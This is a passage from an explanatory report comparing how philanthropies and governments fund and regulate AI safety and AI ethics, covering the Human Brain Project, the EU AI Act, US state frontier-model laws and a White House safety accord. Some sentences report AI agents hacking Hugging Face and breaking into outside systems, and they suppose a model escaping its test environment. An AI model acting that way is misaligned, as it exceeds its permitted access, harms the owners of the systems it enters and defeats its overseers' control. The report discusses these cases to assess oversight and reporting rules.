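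Some organisations are already trying to work together. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 members and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, who wants to stop the development of general AI, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Their plans cover policy, technology, public messaging and markets, and they can pursue these without agreeing on how donors should divide grants.

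### How much influence donors have

A field with one dominant donor tends to study what that donor considers important. Open Philanthropy funded courses, conferences, fellowships and new organisations, and Campos and Schiff think it is hard to overstate how far this let the foundation spread its strategic views. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a forum post about the foundation's global health giving, discusses the worry that one funder with one mindset could spread a philosophical error through a whole system.

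The foundation itself depends heavily on Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which just over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. Relying on a few donors is also risky for the groups they support, as safety organisations learned from the scandal over the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried.

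In an interview with Stanford PACS, Tuna recalled that most people had advised the couple to give to whatever they felt passionate about. They chose instead to work with an outside organisation that would look for the best opportunities. This makes the grants less dependent on the donors' tastes, but it transfers much of the power to grantmakers whom the public didn't choose either.

The number of donors is also growing. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety grants will fall from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Having more donors would be a better safeguard if they thought differently from one another and got their money from different sources. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge of new philanthropy, so some new donors may have made their money from the companies whose products the research examines. The OpenAI Foundation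 is the clearest case, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI. It has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million programme to help cities use advanced AI in public services. The programme may improve those services, but it could also bring AI companies more customers, and it isn't a substitute for paying someone to check the results.

The best-known dispute about donors and companies concerns $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders, including Moskovitz, reply that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere or a little sooner, and that the grant may have given the foundation more say over safety. Money that OpenAI could easily replace would normally bring little influence, but these claims could both be true if the foundation received something other donors would not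 have asked for, such as a role in decisions. A similar grant would have much less effect today, when $30 million covers about three hours of OpenAI's costs.

Personal ties may matter more than grants. Karnofsky, who built up Open Philanthropy's AI programme and left in 2024, now works on safety policy at Anthropic, according to Clearer Thinking. Campos and Schiff compare such ties in general to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives, and worry that funders will avoid projects that company leaders would find hostile. There is some evidence against this. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Coefficient Giving mentions this approvingly in explaining its grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spends the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money, is bolder, with priorities that include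 speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, but it expects to give only about $30 million this year.

Near-term ethics also has influential donors. Humanity AI's first executive director, Beth Goldberg, joined after eight years at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026). Humanity AI also runs a competition that favours projects using open models, which puts it on one side of the dispute over whether companies should release their models' weights. However, because it has ten founding members, one donor changing its mind would affect it less.

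Outsiders could judge all these funders better if they published complete lists of their grants. A commenter on *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, a forum thread, points out that Coefficient Giving used to publish an overview of its giving but now shows only selected grants. Some secrecy is reasonable, such as when a grant funds research on biological weapons. But a critic who suspects the foundation of being too lenient with AI companies can't check this without knowing about its other grants.

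## How governments divide money and law

Governments can fund AI research and pass laws that regulate companies. The same government may focus on the long term in one and the near term in the other. The European Union (EU) spent ten years funding an attempt to simulate the human brain, while its main AI law sets many requirements for software that sorts job applications or scores exams.

Public research budgets are small compared with the company spending described in the previous section. The UK-led Alignment Project awarded just over £27 million (about $36 million) in its first round, which would cover OpenAI's costs for less than four hours. A law requiring OpenAI to spend 1% of its costs on safety would produce about $209 million a quarter, nearly six times the amount of that first round. Public money is still useful for research that no company wants to fund, but a law can redirect far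 larger sums.

### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 as one of two large, long-term research programmes that the EU hoped would also boost European industry. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would simulate the human brain cell by cell within a decade. Such a simulation might have led to general AI, and perhaps to artificial humanity, since a close enough copy of a brain might feel what a brain feels. Many neuroscientists thought the goal far-fetched. The project expected €1 billion but received €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

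The project ran into trouble within a year. In 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and attention. A network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter saying that the project was badly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific course. Independent specialists appointed by the EU recommended setting clearer goals and restoring cognitive neuroscience, and in February 2015 the project's board replaced the three-person committee with a larger one. Markram thought that some neuroscientists had not been ready to unite behind a single vision.

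The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole brain, but it produced a detailed atlas of about 200 brain structures and identified six previously unknown regions. One of its most detailed maps covers a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory and contains around 5 million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in the whole brain. The project led to a clinical trial with 356 people in 11 French hospitals, which tests whether a computer model of a patient's brain can help surgeons find where epileptic seizures start. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also credits the project with technology that restores some sight to blind people.

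The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts more than 3,000 publications. The project published about 12 a month in the first two and a half years and 29 a month in the next two. This increase fits the view of Viktor Jirsa, one of the lead scientists, who said in Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* that the reorganisation put the project on a productive course. But new projects usually take time to publish anything, so output would probably have risen anyway.

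Opinions of the results depend on what people expected. The Conversation describes the project as a successful collaboration because it built shared computing tools, now called EBRAINS, that researchers elsewhere can use. Yves Frégnac, who took part, was less satisfied: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

### What it teaches about distant goals

Markram's promise probably helped the project win its money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who did not take part, doubts that anyone would have funded it without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". When funders back distant goals, researchers who promise only what they can deliver may lose funding to those who promise more.

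The goal was also too vague to guide the work. David Hansel, another outside neuroscientist, complained that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer and that its goal was basically to understand the brain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same complaint about general AI. The EU could have made the next payment depend on first achieving a smaller result, such as a simulated circuit that correctly predicted the outcome of an experiment nobody had yet done. It did release the money in four phases, which let critics ask the Commission to reconsider the project before the second.

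None of this shows that distant goals waste money. Nobody knows what the same €607 million would have achieved as several hundred small grants, and bad management can ruin a modest project too. Many scientists also thought general AI was far-fetched, yet the companies pursuing it have built systems that do hours of research work. Those companies could test each model against the last and sell it, whereas a partly finished brain simulation is difficult to test or sell. John Ngai, who directs the US government's brain research programme, defends gathering data without a grand hypothesis when the steps towards a major goal are uncertain.

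The Human Brain Project is an even weaker guide to long-term AI safety. Neuroscientists could see how far their simulations fell short by comparing them with a real brain, but a government that funds safety research has no equivalent to compare against.

### Other public programmes

The EU's Humane AI project was a much smaller effort to plan what might come next. It brought together 35 partners from 17 countries to draft a research agenda for AI that extends human intelligence instead of replacing it, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Most of the agenda, such as AI systems that can explain their decisions, would suit near-term ethics. But it also included "enabling self-reflection within AI systems", which is close to selfhood, one of the five qualities of artificial humanity. The Commission later dropped its plans for new billion-euro research programmes, so Humane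 AI never grew into one.

China approved its own brain project in 2016 and started it in 2021. The 15-year project is meant to explain how the brain produces thought, improve the diagnosis of brain diseases and develop AI inspired by the brain. A single budget therefore funds both work for today's patients and work toward general AI. Zhu's institute in Beijing takes a different approach, starting with a simulated child rather than neurons.

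Japan's Moonshot programme aims to develop, by 2050, robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people. The programme is building artificial humanity only if its researchers try to give the robots social motives as well as considerate behaviour. A robot could live with a family for years, learn where everything goes and keep out of the way at mealtimes without caring about anyone in the family.

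Britain's largest contribution is to long-term AI safety. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the government's AI Security Institute, was worth over £15 million when the institute published *Announcing the Alignment Project* in July 2025. It has since awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Canada, Australia, charities and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft contribute money or computing power, so some companies are helping to pay for research on the safety of their own products. An advisory board of outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio, provides some protection against their influence, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch.

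The UK AI Security Institute said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Its chief scientist at the time of the launch, Geoffrey Irving, called alignment urgent and under-resourced. He now leads Resolution, whose grant from Coefficient Giving is more than four times what the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes nearer-term work it has also funded, through 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems that are starting to rely on AI.

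In the United States, the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, began a programme in October 2023 on the ethical, legal and social effects of AI. NEH's *Humanities Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* offered up to $750,000 for each new research centre and gave priority to subjects such as privacy, civil rights and trust, which mostly belong to near-term ethics. The agency presented the programme as a response to President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in April the NEH cancelled more than a thousand grants across the humanities.

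The New Real's *Doing AI Differently*, part of a British-led initiative, argues that humanities scholars should help design AI and not only criticise it afterwards. Language models produce texts, which these scholars are trained to interpret. Most of the models also have similar designs, which may suit some cultures better than others. The initiative aims for AI that can represent several interpretations of the same text. A model could do this without any human feeling, so the project concerns the humanities more than artificial humanity.

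### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI separately from the general models that companies build products on. A use is high-risk if it could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. A general model faces the strictest rules for models if it could pose a "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations poses this risk, though they are now reviewing that threshold.

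| | High-risk uses | General models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A program that ranks job applicants | A large language model behind a popular chatbot |
| Main duties | Reduce risks, use good data, keep records, allow human oversight | Test the model, including by attacking it; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; guard against theft |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2025 |
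| Enforcement starts | When the duties apply | 2 August 2026 |

In December 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can fine the developer of a powerful model for failing to assess its risks, but nobody can yet use the EU AI Act's high-risk rules against a vendor whose hiring program discriminates. Older anti-discrimination laws still apply to the vendor. The dates come from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the duties for general models come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

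But some of the earliest rules in the EU's AI Act deal with present harms rather than long-term ones. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to recognise emotions in workplaces and schools. Since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Even the duties for general models cover more than catastrophe. If a model that millions of people used for legal advice gave worse answers to people with foreign names, that could count as a systemic risk to their rights.

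Two of these rules also affect artificial humanity. The ban on recognising emotions limits where companies can use a machine that notices what people feel, and the rule on chatbots makes it harder to pass a machine off as a person. Both rules exist to protect people, and none of the duties the European Commission lists would protect a machine that could suffer.

The high-risk duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and the cost of complying without either. These difficulties are real, since a company cannot easily show that its data is good enough if nobody has defined "good enough". But the regulation also gives an advantage to a vendor that starts selling a hiring program in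 November 2027, which can generally keep selling it without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This rewards vendors for not redesigning old programs, although those whose software depends on frequently updated language models may not benefit for long.

The regulation does help near-term ethics in another way, by letting more companies use sensitive information, such as a person's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The lack of such information was one of the main weaknesses of New York City's hiring audits.

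Some scholars doubt that the high-risk rules will achieve much even when they apply. *The European Union's AI Act* argues that many of the most important provisions leave AI providers to regulate themselves, without adequate oversight or means of redress. If this is right, a vendor could formally meet its duties in 2027 and continue to reject qualified applicants.

### State laws on the most capable models

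American states have moved faster than Congress. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws from California, New York and Illinois on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. They are all based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to PolicyRisk. That computing threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be covered by the EU's strictest rules for models but not by SB 53.

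Large developers in California must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. According to Brookings, they must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it, including the results of their risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

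New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

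These laws mainly serve long-term AI safety, even though they apply to models people use today. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a hiring program wrongly rejected 50,000 people and each lost $30,000 in pay, the total loss would be $1.5 billion. The law would probably not treat this as a catastrophe, because lost pay is not property damage and the program did not help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or escape control.

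The laws may also miss some warnings of a catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) says that in New York, losing control of a model is reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, its developer might not have to report the loss of control. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because crashes are too rare to teach them enough, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

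New York will also exempt the reports it receives from its public records law. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank and avoids giving ideas to attackers. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether officials responded to a warning, and weak official follow-up was a major failing of New York City's hiring-audit law. The state has at least prepared to enforce the RAISE Act. Its attorney general set up a dedicated AI unit in November, before the act took effect, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. Alongside the law, New York is putting $55 million into an AI research centre at a state university.

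### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to four layers of control over frontier models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

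1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems their developers never meant them to enter. Mascellino does not mention discrimination or privacy among the risks. On paper, the accord's outside audits go further than New York's law and would start sooner than those in Illinois. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and it creates no legal requirements, so a company that failed its audit could keep selling the model without breaking any law.

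The administration has since given the companies deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for the internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Outsiders could judge the accord much better if the auditors published their findings, but an earlier federal scheme is not an encouraging precedent. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised (Fortune, 2026). Its rules were still confidential by September, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to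 release them.

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. The White House has proposed one that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress adopted it without replacing the duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws, AI companies could have fewer obligations than they do now.

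Three other proposals go in the opposite direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The other two also contain further controls:

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
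- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Dario Amodei has asked for. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time if general AI arrives as soon as some forecasts predict. All three proposals concern the most capable models, so they would do little for people harmed by a cheap hiring program or benefits system.

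### What drives the choices

Competition with other countries is a common reason for governments to avoid legal duties. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", as quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). At a summit in India in February, American officials promoted exports of American AI and rejected global governance of the technology (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). All members of the G20 group of large economies, including China, have since endorsed a non-binding, American-backed framework for light regulation.

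Competition has less influence on which research governments fund, because officials can present almost any research, near-term or long-term, as good for industry. The EU hoped that simulating the brain would help European companies, and Humane AI promised them a competitive advantage from ethical design. The UK government argues that solving alignment would make people trust AI enough to use it and would keep Britain ahead. Because researchers in any of these fields can appeal to national advantage, the appeal is weak evidence that one field deserves the money more than another.

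Governments act faster after scandals. The accord followed a run of AI safety failures that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the most alarming so far, including several cases of models breaking into outside systems. The incidents helped persuade an administration that dislikes regulation to act, though the result was a promise rather than a law. In Europe, apps that make fake nude images of real people caused similar alarm. The regulation that postponed the rules on hiring software until December 2027 also banned these apps from 2 December 2026. The ban may have come sooner partly because the apps have obvious victims, while a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program was involved. A ban is also much easier to write than a technical standard for fairness.

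Elections can change AI funding and law. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government, after winning the 2024 election. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, which makes stronger AI laws more likely. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Ten-year research programs and laws that take effect in stages have to last through several elections. An independent regulator with its own budget would be harder to remove than an executive order.

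Experts seem to have the most influence when they can point to a decision that officials are about to make. In 2014, neuroscientists protested against the Human Brain Project before its second round of funding, and they changed its leadership and research. But they also had a conflict of interest, because they worked in the field and some had lost funding through the changes they opposed. Governments should expect the same conflict when they ask AI researchers whether to spend more on AI research, or AI companies how strictly to regulate them.
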